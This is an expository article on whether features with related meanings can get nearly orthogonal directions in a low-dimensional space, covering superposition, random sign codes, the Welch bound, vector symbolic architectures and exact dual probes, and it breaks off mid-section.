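# Can features with overlapping meanings be treated as orthogonal in a low-dimensional space?

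## What it means for features to overlap and to share a small space

Each layer of a neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into a list of d numbers, which is a point in a d-dimensional space. Researchers who study trained networks try to work out which properties of the input those numbers represent. People who design symbol systems by hand, with one vector per symbol, work in the same kind of space. In both cases, there are usually far more properties to represent than there are dimensions. A layer may have a few thousand dimensions, but a competent reader of English knows many more concepts than that. The concepts therefore have to share the space, and many of them, such as dogs and wolves or December and Christmas, are related before anyone assigns them vectors.

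### Features, sums and readouts

A feature is a property of an input, such as "mentions a dog", that a representation may record. Its value measures how strongly the property is present. Researchers use the word loosely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property a human would understand, and any property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They used the last one but said they were not very attached to it. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) treat a feature as a function of the text alone, so "is about dogs" has a value for every text whether or not any model records it. That definition is convenient here because it separates facts about the world from facts about the vectors.

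Suppose there are m features. Feature i has value $z_i$ on a given input, and a fixed vector $a_i$, its representation vector, that the system adds to the representation in proportion to that value. The whole representation is then a weighted sum:

$$h = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots + z_m a_m$$

To get a value back out, take an inner product: multiply two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up the results. For vectors of length one, the inner product is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. The vector used for reading feature i is its probe vector, $b_i$, and the readout splits into two parts:

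$$\langle b_i, h\rangle = z_i \langle b_i, a_i\rangle + \sum_{j \neq i} z_j \langle b_i, a_j\rangle$$

The first part is the signal. The second is interference, the contribution of every other active feature. Interference raises or lowers the reading, depending on its sign.

The simplest choice is to read each feature with the same vector used to write it, $b_i = a_i$, but the probe can be a different vector. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two features, "cat" and "happy", whose representation vectors are at an angle well below 90 degrees. The cat probe is perpendicular to the happy representation vector, and the happy probe is perpendicular to the cat representation vector, so both values can be read exactly. A clean readout requires each feature's probe to have zero inner product with the other features' representation vectors. The representation vectors themselves can still overlap,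 meaning that their inner product with each other is non-zero.

The idea that networks store features as weighted sums is a hypothesis, known as the linear representation hypothesis. It has exceptions, and whether it holds depends on which features one picks. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction captures. It also describes an experiment on a network trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes trained to tell "my" stones from "yours" reached 99% accuracy. Earlier probes, trained to tell black stones from white, had reached only 62–75%, which on its own looked like evidence against linear storage. Any claim about the angle between two features therefore assumes that those were the right features to look for.

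### Orthogonal, nearly orthogonal, linearly independent

Three conditions on a set of vectors get mixed up in discussions of this subject.

Vectors are orthogonal when every pair has an inner product of zero. They are nearly orthogonal when the absolute value of every pair's cosine is below a stated bound. A bound of 0.01 is much stricter than one of 0.3, and the difference matters because small overlaps add up. Ten active features that each add 0.1 to a readout can together shift it by a whole unit. Vectors are linearly independent when none of them is a weighted sum of the others. This condition places almost no limit on the angles between them. Two vectors five degrees apart are linearly independent, even though their cosine is 0.996.

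Nonzero vectors that are mutually orthogonal are also linearly independent. If a weighted sum of them equals zero, taking its inner product with any one of the vectors eliminates every other term, so that vector's weight must be zero. A d-dimensional space holds at most d linearly independent vectors, so it holds at most d mutually orthogonal nonzero ones. If the number of features, m, exceeds d, either some features go unrecorded or at least one pair of directions overlaps.

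As Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out, the count establishes no more than that. It does not follow that every feature overlaps another, or that anyone can still recover the values. (Shi and colleagues write d for the number of features and m for the number of dimensions; the letters here go the other way round, with k for the number of features active at once.)

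Near-orthogonality rules out two directions five degrees apart, which linear independence allows. But nearly orthogonal directions need not be linearly independent, and for a fixed limit on how far each pair may deviate from a right angle, far more than d of them can fit in d dimensions.

### Overlap in meaning

Dog and wolf overlap in a sense that has nothing to do with vectors. There are at least four such relations between features.

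Dog and wolf are similar because most of what is true of one is true of the other. Mammal entails animal, since every mammal is an animal. December and Christmas co-occur, meaning that a text that mentions one is more likely than most to mention the other. Red and green exclude each other, since a shape can't be both colors all over. Olah (2023) observes in *Distributed Representations*, an informal note, that many features are mutually exclusive in this way.

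Two features can have one of these relations without the others. December and Christmas often appear together, although one is a month and the other a holiday. Red and green are similar because both are colours, but they exclude each other. Dogs and wolves are alike, but how often they share a paragraph depends on whether the text comes from a zoology textbook or from pet food advertisements. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, counted words in a large sample of Wikipedia text and found that January appears with February and December more often than with August, although all four are months.

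Entailment runs one way, from mammal to animal, whereas the cosine between two vectors is the same in both directions. A single angle can therefore show that two features are related, but not which one implies the other. According to Lee and colleagues, this sort of difficulty led earlier researchers to build special representations for hierarchies, such as nested boxes and curved spaces, because they thought ordinary vectors suited hierarchies badly.

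"Overlapping features" might mean features that are related in the world or features whose directions overlap. The views below differ on whether features that are related in the world should also have overlapping directions.

### Dog, wolf and invoice in two dimensions

As an example, three features (dog, wolf and invoice) share a two-dimensional space. Each feature has value 1 when present and 0 when absent. Each has a representation vector of length one, which is also its probe.

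In arrangement (a), the three directions are spread as evenly as possible, 120 degrees apart. Every pair has a cosine of −0.5, so dog is no closer to wolf than to invoice. In arrangement (b), the angles reflect how similar the meanings are, with dog at 0 degrees, wolf at 30 and invoice at 105. The raw readouts are as follows.

| Features present | (a) dog, wolf, invoice | (b) dog, wolf, invoice |
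|---|---|---|
| dog | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0.87, −0.26 |
| wolf | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0.87, 1, 0.26 |
| invoice | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | −0.26, 0.26, 1 |
| dog and wolf | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 1.87, 1.87, 0 |

Arrangement (a) works very well when features appear one at a time. The interference on the absent features is always negative, so the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a neural network operation that replaces negative readings with zero, removes it entirely. Shi and colleagues use this triangle as a worked example and note that recovery is exact whatever the strength of the single active feature.

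When dog and wolf are both present, however, each lowers the other's readout to 0.5. Doubling the readouts would correct them for this input but make them wrong for inputs with a single feature. When all three features are present, the vectors cancel and the representation is zero, the same as for an input with none of them, so no decoder can tell those two inputs apart.

Arrangement (b) has the opposite strengths. When dog and wolf appear together, the reading is 1.87 on each and exactly 0 on invoice, because the invoice direction is perpendicular to the line midway between the two animals. Dividing the dog and wolf readings by 1.87 recovers both values exactly. Dog's rescaled reading of 1 is made up of 0.54 from dog itself and 0.46 from wolf, so interference supplies nearly half of the correct answer. Prieto and colleagues call this kind of helpful interference constructive. But when dog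 appears alone, the reading on wolf is still 0.87 before rescaling. Afterwards the readings are 0.54 on dog and 0.46 on wolf, which barely distinguish the two animals.

If lone dogs and lone wolves are equally common, (b) is the better choice once roughly half of the inputs that mention either animal mention both. This estimate compares the squared errors summed over the three readouts, with the cut-off applied in both arrangements and the rescaling in (b). An input with both animals has an error of 0.5 in (a) and none in (b). An input with only one animal has no error in (a) and an error of about 0.46 in (b), averaged over dog and wolf. An invoice alone adds an error of about 0.02 in (b), which hardly matters unless invoices are very common. A different error measure or a better decoder would change the threshold.

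Arrangement (b) suits features that occur together, and (a) suits features that occur apart. The calculation did not use similarity itself. If dog and wolf had been just as similar but never present in the same input, placing them 30 degrees apart would only have made the result worse by this measure. Similarity could still justify a small angle for other reasons, for instance if later steps treat dogs and wolves alike, so that mistaking one for the other does little harm.

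Without invoice, the example has only dog and wolf, two linearly independent vectors 30 degrees apart in two dimensions. A dog probe of length 2 at −60 degrees is perpendicular to wolf and gives exactly 1 for dog. A wolf probe of length 2 at 90 degrees is perpendicular to dog and gives exactly 1 for wolf. Both features can therefore be read accurately despite their heavy overlap, provided there is no noise for the longer probes to magnify. When invoice is included, it is a weighted sum of the other two vectors. An invoice alone gives −1.93 on the dog probe and 1.93 on the wolf probe, the same readings as a mixture of dog and wolf with those weights, so these probes cannot be used to distinguish the two.

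### Superposition, and what only looks like it

Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, along overlapping directions from which the features can still be recovered. A plane can contain a thousand directions, but they are useful only if a decoder can recover the features' values.

Definitions differ on borderline cases. Prieto and colleagues require that every feature in the set overlap at least one other, and that a single decoder recover each feature up to a stated fraction of its variance. Dog and wolf without invoice would qualify, though they are only two features in two dimensions. Elhage and colleagues' test excludes this pair because it requires that the matrix of inner products among all the representation vectors not be invertible. This happens if and only if the vectors are linearly dependent, as they always are when m exceeds d.

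Whether features count as recovered also depends on the decoder and the inputs. Shi and colleagues consider the smallest case, two independent features on a single line pointing in opposite directions, so that the representation is the first value minus the second. Each feature is present with probability p. A ReLU decoder makes errors only when both are present, and the share of each feature's variance that it explains is 1 − p/(1 − p), which approaches 1 as p shrinks. The best linear decoder explains one half, however rare the features are. The same representation therefore counts as superposition or not depending on the decoder. The improvement with rarity is why much of this subject assumes sparsity, meaning that at most k of the m features are active on any one input, with k small.

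A neuron, meaning one coordinate of a layer's output, can be polysemantic (respond to several unrelated features) without superposition, though people often mistake one for the other. Rotation alone can make neurons polysemantic. If dog lies along the first neuron's axis and invoice along the second's, turning both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features (with a response of 0.71 in size, sometimes negative). The space still holds two features in two dimensions, their directions are still perpendicular, and turning them back restores the original code. Olah calls this a trivial sense in which a representation can be distributed over neurons, since the underlying geometry does not change. Because rotation preserves every inner product between directions, it cannot make invoice, dog and wolf all perpendicular to one another when they lie in the same plane.

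### Three answers

Views differ on whether features with overlapping meanings should get orthogonal directions when there is not room for all of them. Elhage and colleagues set out the view that nearly perpendicular directions are good enough, because sparse features seldom interfere and a network can filter out the little interference that remains. A second view, made precise by Garg and colleagues' distinction between representation and probe vectors, is that directions may overlap a good deal as long as the right readout, or a better-chosen measure of angle, separates them. Work by Prieto and colleagues provides the basis for a third view, that orthogonality is the wrong goal and directions should overlap where meanings do, because related features can then help to reconstruct one another.

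## The view that nearly orthogonal directions are good enough

At most d directions in a d-dimensional space can be exactly perpendicular, but Elhage and colleagues' case for superposition does not depend on exact right angles. If the angle between each pair of directions can differ from a right angle by a few degrees, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with d, and the resulting errors stay small while few features are active at once. Most of the mathematics behind this view concerns random vectors, which are surprisingly close to orthogonal without being designed that way.

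### How many directions fit

A random sign vector has d coordinates, each set to 1/√d or −1/√d by a coin toss, so its length is one. The cosine between two such vectors is a sum of d terms, each equally likely to be 1/d or −1/d. The positive and negative terms mostly cancel, and the cosine has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is about 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions.

Cosines much larger than that are very rare. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about sums of independent random terms, gives

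$$P\big(|\langle a_i, a_j\rangle| > \mu\big) \le 2e^{-d\mu^2/2}$$

A set of m vectors contains m(m − 1)/2 pairs. The chance that at least one pair exceeds μ is at most the sum of the chances for all the pairs, which is less than $m^2 e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. Garg and colleagues use this argument to construct their sets of directions. For a million vectors in 4,096 dimensions and μ = 0.13, this bound is about 0.0009. If a million sign vectors are drawn at random, the chance that every pair lies within about 7.5 degrees of a right angle is therefore more than 99.9%.

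Because d is in the exponent, doubling the dimensions squares the number of directions, so 8,192 dimensions have room for a trillion at the same tolerance. But μ is squared, so halving the tolerance takes four times as many dimensions. By the same argument, keeping a million directions within 0.01 of perpendicular takes about 550,000 dimensions, over half as many as giving each feature its own dimension would take.

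### What the overlaps do to a reading

Suppose that 50 of the million features are active, each with value 1, and that each feature's representation vector is also its probe. The probe for an inactive feature should return 0, but it returns the sum of that feature's cosines with the 50 active directions.

If all 50 cosines were at the limit of 0.13 and had the same sign, the reading for the absent feature would be 6.5, far above the 1 that a present feature should give. In general, the error can be as large as k times μ, where k is the number of features present and μ is the limit on the cosines. By this worst-case measure, a million directions in 4,096 dimensions are useless for reading 50 features at once.

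But that calculation assumes that 50 overlaps are all large and have the same sign. If the choice of active features is unrelated to how the directions are arranged, the signs are effectively random and the overlaps mostly cancel. Their sum then has a standard deviation of about √(k/d), which is 0.11 here. With a cut-off of 0.5, halfway between absent and present, a false alarm requires a sum about 4.5 standard deviations above zero. A typical input therefore produces about three false alarms among a million absent features, and almost never causes one of the 50 present features to be missed.

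Some inputs would still produce large errors. Among a million random directions, the 50 closest to a given one have cosines with it of around 0.065, so an input containing only those 50 features would raise the reading for the given direction's feature to about 3.2, even though that feature is absent. Such an input would almost never occur by chance, because there are far too many ways to choose 50 features from a million. It would occur regularly only if the features with the closest directions also tended to occur together.

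The number of dimensions required depends heavily on whether readings must be accurate for every possible input or only for typical ones. To keep every reading within ε of the truth for every possible input, the argument above sets μ to ε/k, which takes about 4k² ln(m)/ε² dimensions. If the input is instead fixed before the vectors are drawn, applying Hoeffding's inequality to the whole sum shows that about 2k ln(2m)/ε² dimensions are usually more than enough to keep all m readings within ε. For a million features, 50 of them active, and an ε of 0.5, the first formula gives about 550,000 dimensions and the second about 5,800. This difference is the strongest point in favour of the view. If directions ignore meaning, the smaller number is the relevant one, because texts are not chosen to exploit the angles between the vectors.

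### The smallest overlap possible

A cleverer arrangement than a random one can reduce the largest overlap, but only so far. The Welch bound, which dates from 1974, states that among any m unit vectors in d dimensions, with m greater than d, at least one pair has a cosine of size at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{m-d}{d(m-1)}}$$

Shi and colleagues give the short proof, which uses an m-by-m table of the inner products of all the vectors. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the table's eigenvalues add up to m. At most d of them are non-zero, because the vectors are in d dimensions. For a fixed total, the sum of squares is smallest when the numbers are equal, so the squared eigenvalues add up to at least m²/d. The squares of all the table's entries have the same sum. Subtracting m for the diagonal leaves at least m(m − d)/d as the sum of the squares of the m(m − 1) off-diagonal entries. The average of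 these squares is therefore at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)), and so is the largest.

For three directions in a plane, the bound is 0.5, which the 120-degree arrangement of dog, wolf and invoice achieves exactly. For 1,000 directions in 100 dimensions, it is about 0.095. For a million in 4,096 dimensions, it is 0.016, almost exactly 1/√d, which is the standard deviation of the cosine between two random vectors. Random vectors therefore overlap on average about as little as any set of vectors can, but a few pairs among the hundreds of billions overlap much more, with cosines of around 0.1.

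An optimiser can remove much of that excess. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, started from random unit vectors and used 5,000 steps of gradient descent to shrink the largest overlaps. For sets of m vectors in d dimensions, with m up to 32,000 and d up to 4,096, the largest remaining cosine was close to √(1.29 ln(m/d)/d), with an average error of about 8%. For the largest set, this formula gives 0.025, compared with 0.088 from Guha's matching formula for the best of 1,000 random draws and a Welch bound of 0.015.

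Guha also applied this approach to Llama 2 7B, a language model with 4,096 dimensions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words and pieces of words). From the cosines between the model's token vectors, Guha estimated that it tolerates overlaps of up to 0.0645. At that tolerance, the random formula allows 277 directions. For optimised vectors, Guha used a more flexible version of the formula, with four fitted constants instead of one, and got about 40 million. The one-constant formula above would give about 2 billion, so the estimate depends heavily on the exact fit. Guha took the model's 32,000 tokens as a sign that training packs vectors far more tightly than chance does, but the token count and the formula's limit aren't directly comparable. Guha set the tolerance at two standard deviations above the average cosine, which some pairs exceed, especially variants of one word such as "cat" and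 "cats", whereas both formulas require every pair to stay below it. The optimisation experiment is better evidence that tighter packing is possible. Guha also stresses that the 40 million figure estimates how many directions could fit in the space, not how many features the model uses.

### What a guarantee for every input costs

The bound of k times μ is pessimistic. Combined with the Welch bound, it can't certify a set of directions in fewer than about k²/(2ε²) dimensions once m is at least 2d, but that limit might only reflect a weak method of proof. Perhaps other directions, with probes that differ from the representation vectors, could work in far fewer dimensions.

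Garg and colleagues consider fixed linear probes that must read each of m features to within ε for every input with at most k active features. They prove that order k² log m dimensions are enough and that order (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary, up to constants that depend on ε. The first bound follows from the random construction above, with μ set to ε/k. The two bounds differ only by logarithmic factors, so no construction that meets this requirement can use far fewer dimensions.

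The proof that so many dimensions are necessary has to cover every possible choice of probes. Suppose some probe has an inner product larger than ε/k in size with the representation vectors of 2k other features. At least k of these inner products share a sign. If only those k features are active, the probe's output exceeds ε in size even though its own feature is absent. A code that meets the requirement therefore can't contain such a probe, and the rest of the proof must show that every code with too few dimensions does contain one.

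The inner products between every probe and every representation vector form a table. Its diagonal is close to 1, and its rank, the number of linearly independent rows, is at most d. By a theorem Noga Alon published in 2003, a large table with ones on the diagonal and very small entries everywhere else must have high rank. So if d is too small, the table has at least one large entry off the diagonal. One such entry is not enough to break the code, but the theorem also applies to any part of the table whose rows and columns represent the same features. Garg and colleagues apply it to every group of m/(4k + 1) features and find that each group contains an interfering pair.

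In a graph with a dot for each feature and a line between every interfering pair, every group of m/(4k + 1) dots contains at least one line. Turán's theorem, a classical result about graphs, then gives a minimum number of lines, which works out to an average of at least 2k large entries per probe. Some probe therefore has at least 2k interfering features, and the code fails.

The argument rightly concerns the overlap between probes and representation vectors, since Garg and colleagues also build codes that work even though the representation vectors are highly correlated. The lower bound requires a condition on ε, which for a million features and an ε of 0.5 holds only when k is about 36 or less.

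For features that are either present or absent, Garg and colleagues prove that the lower bound still holds if we add a constant to the linear reading and then apply any increasing function, such as a ReLU. An increasing function can't change the order of two readings, so if it separates the inputs with a feature from those without, a threshold on the linear reading would have separated them too. The ReLU worked for the three directions in a plane because only one feature was active at a time, but here the guarantee has to cover every combination of features.

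A decoder that considers all the features together can do much better. In 2006, Candès, Romberg, Tao and Donoho published the main results of compressed sensing, which imply that on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions are enough to recover every value exactly. Of all the lists of feature values that would add up to the observed representation, their decoder, basis pursuit, picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values.

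To see where k log(m/k) comes from, suppose that two different inputs, each with at most k active features, had the same representation. Their difference would be a combination of at most 2k representation vectors that cancels to zero. The code must prevent this, and basis pursuit also requires such combinations to keep roughly the length they would have if the vectors were orthogonal. The logarithm of the number of groups of 2k features is of order k log(m/k). The chance that random vectors fail for any one group shrinks exponentially as d grows, so a d of that order is enough for all the groups. Wide angles alone don't guarantee this, since the three directions at 120 degrees are as far apart as three directions can be and still cancel when all three features are equally active.

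For a million features with 10 active at once, the three widths compare as follows, with natural logarithms and without the constants.

| Requirement for every input | Order of d | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes: enough | k² log m | 1,400 |
| Linear probes: necessary | (k²/log k) log(m/k) | 500 |
| Basis pursuit: enough | k log(m/k) | 115 |

The constants matter in practice, since the random construction with an ε of 0.5 multiplies the first figure by 16, but for large k the gap between k² and k matters more. A neuron in the next layer of a network applies a simple function to an inner product, so it can't carry out basis pursuit in one step. The k² bounds therefore apply if its reading has to be right on every input. If the reading only has to be right on typical inputs, the earlier calculation for a fixed input shows that a width proportional to k, up to a logarithmic factor, is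 also enough for linear probes.

### Random codes as a design

Engineers and cognitive scientists built systems on this principle long before anyone looked for it inside language models. Vector symbolic architectures, also called hyperdimensional computing, represent symbols as long vectors and manipulate them with a few arithmetic operations. Kleyko, Davies and colleagues (2021) write in *Vector Symbolic Architectures as a Computing Framework for Nanoscale Hardware* that the approach began in cognitive psychology and neuroscience as a way for a network to reason with symbols. They recommend it for cheap, error-prone hardware because it tolerates noise. Their rule of thumb is to use more than 1,000 dimensions.

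Each basic symbol gets a random vector, here with entries of +1 and −1, so readings must be divided by d. The system stores a set of symbols by adding their vectors, which is called bundling. The result is the previous section's weighted sum with every active feature at value 1, and it resembles each of the vectors added.

Binding links two symbols, such as a property and its value. The simplest version multiplies their vectors coordinate by coordinate. The product is nearly perpendicular to both originals, so each linked pair effectively gets a new random direction. Multiplying the product by one of the originals recovers the other, because every coordinate is +1 or −1 and squares to 1. Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel (2020), in *A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, trace the idea to Paul Smolensky, who bound two vectors by forming the table of all products of their coordinates.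 That table allows exact recovery but has d² entries and grows with every further binding. Later designs compress the result back into d numbers, which introduces some noise.

Schlegel and colleagues illustrate this with a record for the United States (the symbol × here stands for binding):

$$R_{USA} = \text{name} \times \text{USA} + \text{currency} \times \text{dollar} + \text{capital} \times \text{Washington}$$

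To look up the currency, we multiply the record by the vector for "currency". The middle term becomes the vector for "dollar". The other two become products that match no known symbol and act as random noise. A step called clean-up then compares the noisy result with a codebook of all the symbols and returns the nearest one.

The same arithmetic can answer Pentti Kanerva's question, "What is the dollar of Mexico?" The US record is multiplied by a similar record for Mexico, and the result is multiplied by "dollar". Of the nine terms in the product of the records, the one that pairs "dollar" with "peso" leaves "peso" exactly, and the other eight become noise. In 10,000 dimensions, the noise on any codebook entry has a standard deviation of about 0.03, against a signal of 1. Every step relies on unrelated vectors being almost perpendicular. If "currency" and "capital" had similar vectors, looking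 up the US currency would return "dollar" plus a large component of "Washington".

### How much a bundle can hold

When 20 symbols from a codebook of 10,000 are bundled in 1,000 dimensions, an absent symbol should read 0 but picks up noise from the stored ones, with a standard deviation of √(20/1000), or about 0.14. The largest reading among the 9,980 absent symbols will usually fall between 0.5 and 0.6. The stored symbols read 1 plus or minus similar noise, and the lowest of the 20 will typically be around 0.74. The 20 highest readings therefore nearly always belong to the stored symbols, even though the codebook has ten times as many symbols as there are dimensions.

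Mirus, Stewart and Conradt (2020), in *Analyzing the Capacity of Distributed Vector Representations to Encode Spatial Information*, measured how many nearly orthogonal vectors can be stored in a sum. They generated a set of random vectors, added up half of them, and compared the sum with every vector in the set. A vector counted as stored if its cosine with the sum was above 2/√d, or 3/√d for a stricter test, where d is the number of dimensions. In 256, 512 and 1,024 dimensions, the sum could hold about 50, 100 and 200 vectors on the looser test and 25, 50 and 100 on the stricter one. With more than 80 vectors stored in 256 dimensions, it was nearly impossible to distinguish them from the vectors left out of the sum.

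A short calculation explains most of these figures. The sum of k nearly perpendicular unit vectors has length about √k, so its cosine with each member is about 1/√k. This cosine falls below 2/√d when k passes d/4, and below 3/√d when k passes d/9. In 256 dimensions, these limits are 64 and 28 vectors, slightly above what Mirus and colleagues measured. Capacity on these tests is therefore proportional to d, which agrees with Kleyko and colleagues' remark that capacity grows roughly linearly with d and depends little on design details.

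However, the test involved only as many absent vectors as stored ones, and a large codebook makes the task much harder. With 100 symbols stored in 1,000 dimensions, which is within the limit of d/9, the noise on an absent symbol has a standard deviation of 0.32. Among 9,900 absent symbols, the highest reading will be about 1.2, which is above that of a typical stored symbol. This effect grows slowly, because it depends only on the logarithm of the codebook's size.

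*Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang, 2023) turned such estimates into theorems. It describes a set as a list of zeros and ones, with one entry for each symbol in the codebook, and bundling as multiplication of that list by a table of random signs. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, this multiplication roughly preserves lengths and inner products. The inner product of two lists is the number of symbols the sets share, so the inner product of their bundles estimates that number.

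Clarkson and colleagues show that d of order N log M is enough to answer M such questions correctly after rounding to the nearest whole number, with a fixed chance of failure. Here N is the largest product of the sizes of two sets being compared. Asking whether one symbol belongs to a set of k compares sets of sizes 1 and k, so d of order k log m is enough to check the whole codebook. For comparisons between two sets of k symbols, d of order k² log M is enough. These results assume that the sets are chosen before anyone draws the random signs, which is why the dimension for membership grows with k here and with k² in the theorem of Garg and colleagues.

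### When dog and wolf get similar codes

Suppose a designer gives dog and wolf vectors with a cosine of 0.8 because the animals are alike, and the bundle of 20 symbols contains dog but not wolf. Wolf's reading is then about 0.8, plus or minus the usual noise. This is well above the highest reading of any unrelated absent symbol and, more often than not, above the lowest reading of a stored symbol, so clean-up will wrongly report wolf as stored.

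Extra dimensions help much less with overlap between related symbols than with random noise. They shrink the noise, but the reading for the absent wolf settles at 0.8 instead of falling to 0. The gap between a stored symbol and its absent relative is therefore 0.2, compared with 1 for unrelated symbols. Keeping the same margin for error requires noise five times smaller, which takes 25 times as many dimensions. The problem is worse when several relatives are stored. If wolf, fox and coyote are all stored and each has a cosine of 0.8 with dog, dog's reading is 2.4 even though it is absent. An unrelated symbol that is present has a reading of only 1, so no single threshold classifies both correctly.

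This is why designers of these systems give basic symbols unrelated codes by default. Schlegel and colleagues recommend random vectors for symbols with no known relation to encode, so that the symbols stay distinguishable despite noise. Designers encode known relations in compound vectors. For example, a designer might keep a random vector for the name "dog" and describe the animal separately by bundling its properties. If the descriptions of dog and wolf each contain five properties and share four, their bundles have a cosine of about 0.8, which reflects their similarity in meaning. The designer can then compare the animals by their descriptions and still use the names to identify which animal was mentioned.

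The exceptions are cases where an inexact match should still count. Schlegel and colleagues point out that a query for "monetary unit" can still find the dollar if that phrase has a vector similar to the one for "currency". Inexact matches matter more for numbers. With random codes, a temperature of 20.0 degrees would be as unlike 20.1 as 90, so a slight measurement error would lose the match completely. Kleyko and colleagues therefore describe codes for real-valued quantities in which similar values have correlated vectors.

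Mirus and colleagues use codes of this kind to represent the positions of vehicles around a self-driving car. They raise one random vector to the power x and another to the power y, using a form of multiplication suited to vectors, and bind the results. Comparing the stored vector with codes for points across a grid produces a peak at the vehicle's position. Storing two positions instead of one lowered the peaks from about 0.7 to 0.5. As they added more vehicles of the same type, the readings at positions with no vehicle also rose. A slightly wrong position is usually tolerable, but mistaking a dog for a wolf may not be.

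### The conditions behind the numbers

The favourable figures in this section all require sparsity and a fairly large space. When a quarter as many features are active as there are dimensions, the typical error √(k/d) is already 0.5, and with a large codebook the readings become unreliable with far fewer active features. The claim that high-dimensional space has plenty of room is true of thousands of dimensions but is little guide to spaces with dozens. Even in 100 dimensions with 1,000 features, five active features produce noise with a standard deviation of 0.22, and a cut-off of 0.5 gives about 13 false alarms for those five features.

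The remaining condition is that directions are unrelated to meaning, and violations are easy to miss. Random overlaps cancel because their signs differ, but if features that occur together tend even slightly to point the same way, their overlaps add up. If 50 active features overlap an absent one with an average cosine of 0.01, they raise its reading by 0.5, more than four times the random error of 0.11. That average is smaller than the typical overlap between random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, so checking that every pair is nearly perpendicular would not reveal the problem. A designer can rule it out by drawing the directions at random, but training a network does not guarantee that the problem is absent, because gradient descent adjusts all the directions using data in which related features keep appearing together.

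## The view that the right readout or inner product removes the overlap

When the overlaps between related features add up, one remedy is to change the readout and leave the directions as they are. Another is to change the inner product so that directions close together under the usual measure of angle count as perpendicular.

### Exact probes for overlapping directions

Suppose dog and wolf have representation vectors $a_1$ and $a_2$ of length one, with cosine c. The following probe reads dog exactly:

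$$b_1 = \frac{a_1 - c\,a_2}{1 - c^2}$$

The numerator is dog's vector minus its component along wolf's. Its inner product with $a_2$ is c − c = 0, so wolf contributes nothing to the reading. Its inner product with $a_1$ is 1 − c², and dividing by 1 − c² gives 1. Swapping the two vectors gives the probe for wolf. Probes that return 1 for their own feature and 0 for every other are dual to the representation vectors.

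Any set of linearly independent vectors has dual probes, each of which returns 1 for its own vector and 0 for the others. If the representation vectors are the columns of a matrix $A$, the probes are the columns of $A(A^\top A)^{-1}$. But if one vector is a weighted sum of the others, a probe that returns 0 for the others must also return 0 for that vector. In a $d$-dimensional space, exact probes for all the features can therefore exist only if there are at most $d$ features.

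### The price in noise

The probe $b_1$ has length 1/√(1 − c²), which grows as the two directions approach each other. The length matters because real representations also contain noise, meaning anything the listed features don't account for. If the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction, the error in the reading has standard deviation σ times the probe's length.

The table uses σ = 0.1 and a cut-off of 0.5 between absent and present. The last column gives the chance of a false alarm when dog is absent.

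| Cosine of dog and wolf | Noise multiplied by | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1 in 130,000 |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 1 in 70 |
| 0.99 | 7.1 | 1 in 4 |

Every linear probe that returns 0 for wolf has this drawback, because it can use only the part of dog's vector that is perpendicular to wolf's, which has length √(1 − c²). A probe can be shorter if it allows a little interference from wolf, and the best compromise depends on how noisy the representation is and how often wolves appear.

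With more than two features, the amount by which a dual probe amplifies noise depends on how much of the feature's vector lies outside the span of all the others, which pairwise cosines predict poorly. If a hundred linearly independent vectors all have cosines of 0.9 with one another, their dual probes multiply the noise by about 3.1, not much more than for two such vectors. By contrast, 4,096 random directions in 4,096 dimensions have typical cosines of only 0.016, but the part of each vector outside the span of the others typically has a length of about 0.01, so its dual probe multiplies the noise by about 95. With half as many random directions, the factor is only 1.4. Dual probes therefore amplify noise only modestly when there are few features compared with dimensions, even if the features overlap heavily, but the amplification becomes very large as the number of features approaches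 the number of dimensions.

### Tensor products

Designers of symbol systems were using exact probes decades ago. Smolensky's tensor products, published in 1990, represent a structure by binding each filler to a role. For "the dog chases the wolf", the fillers are dog and wolf and the roles are subject and object:

$$T = \text{dog} \otimes \text{subject} + \text{wolf} \otimes \text{object}$$

Here ⊗ stands for his table of coordinate products. Multiplying T by a vector u gives dog times ⟨subject, u⟩ plus wolf times ⟨object, u⟩. Suppose the two role vectors have length one and the cosine between them is 0.6. Then using the subject vector as u gives dog plus 0.6 times wolf, while using the dual probe for subject gives exactly dog.

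Exact unbinding therefore requires only that the roles be linearly independent. In the earlier example, where "currency" and "capital" had similar vectors, looking up the currency of the United States also returned part of the vector for "Washington" because that system used each role's own vector as the key. Smolensky's scheme puts no condition on the fillers, although noise can make two very similar fillers hard to tell apart after unbinding.

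The number of roles can't exceed the number of dimensions in the role vectors. This hardly matters for grammar, since a sentence has few roles, but it would severely limit a layer that records a million features.

### Accurate readings from directions that nearly coincide

Once m exceeds d, exact probes for every feature are impossible, but approximate ones can still work on sparse inputs. Garg and colleagues show that they can work even when all the representation vectors point in nearly the same direction. Their construction starts with nearly orthogonal unit vectors: one vector $c_i$ for each feature, plus two more, $a^*$ and $b^*$. It then adds a multiple of $a^*$ to every representation vector and the same multiple of $b^*$ to every probe:

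$$a_i = c_i + \lambda a^*, \qquad b_i = c_i + \lambda b^*$$

With λ = 3, each representation vector contains three times as much of the shared direction as of its own. Any two representation vectors have a cosine of about λ²/(1 + λ²) = 0.9, as do any two probes, while a feature's probe and its own representation vector have a cosine of only about 0.1. The readings are still accurate because $a^*$ and $b^*$ are nearly perpendicular to each other and to every $c_i$, so the inner product of $b_i$ with $a_j$ is close to that of $c_i$ with $c_j$.

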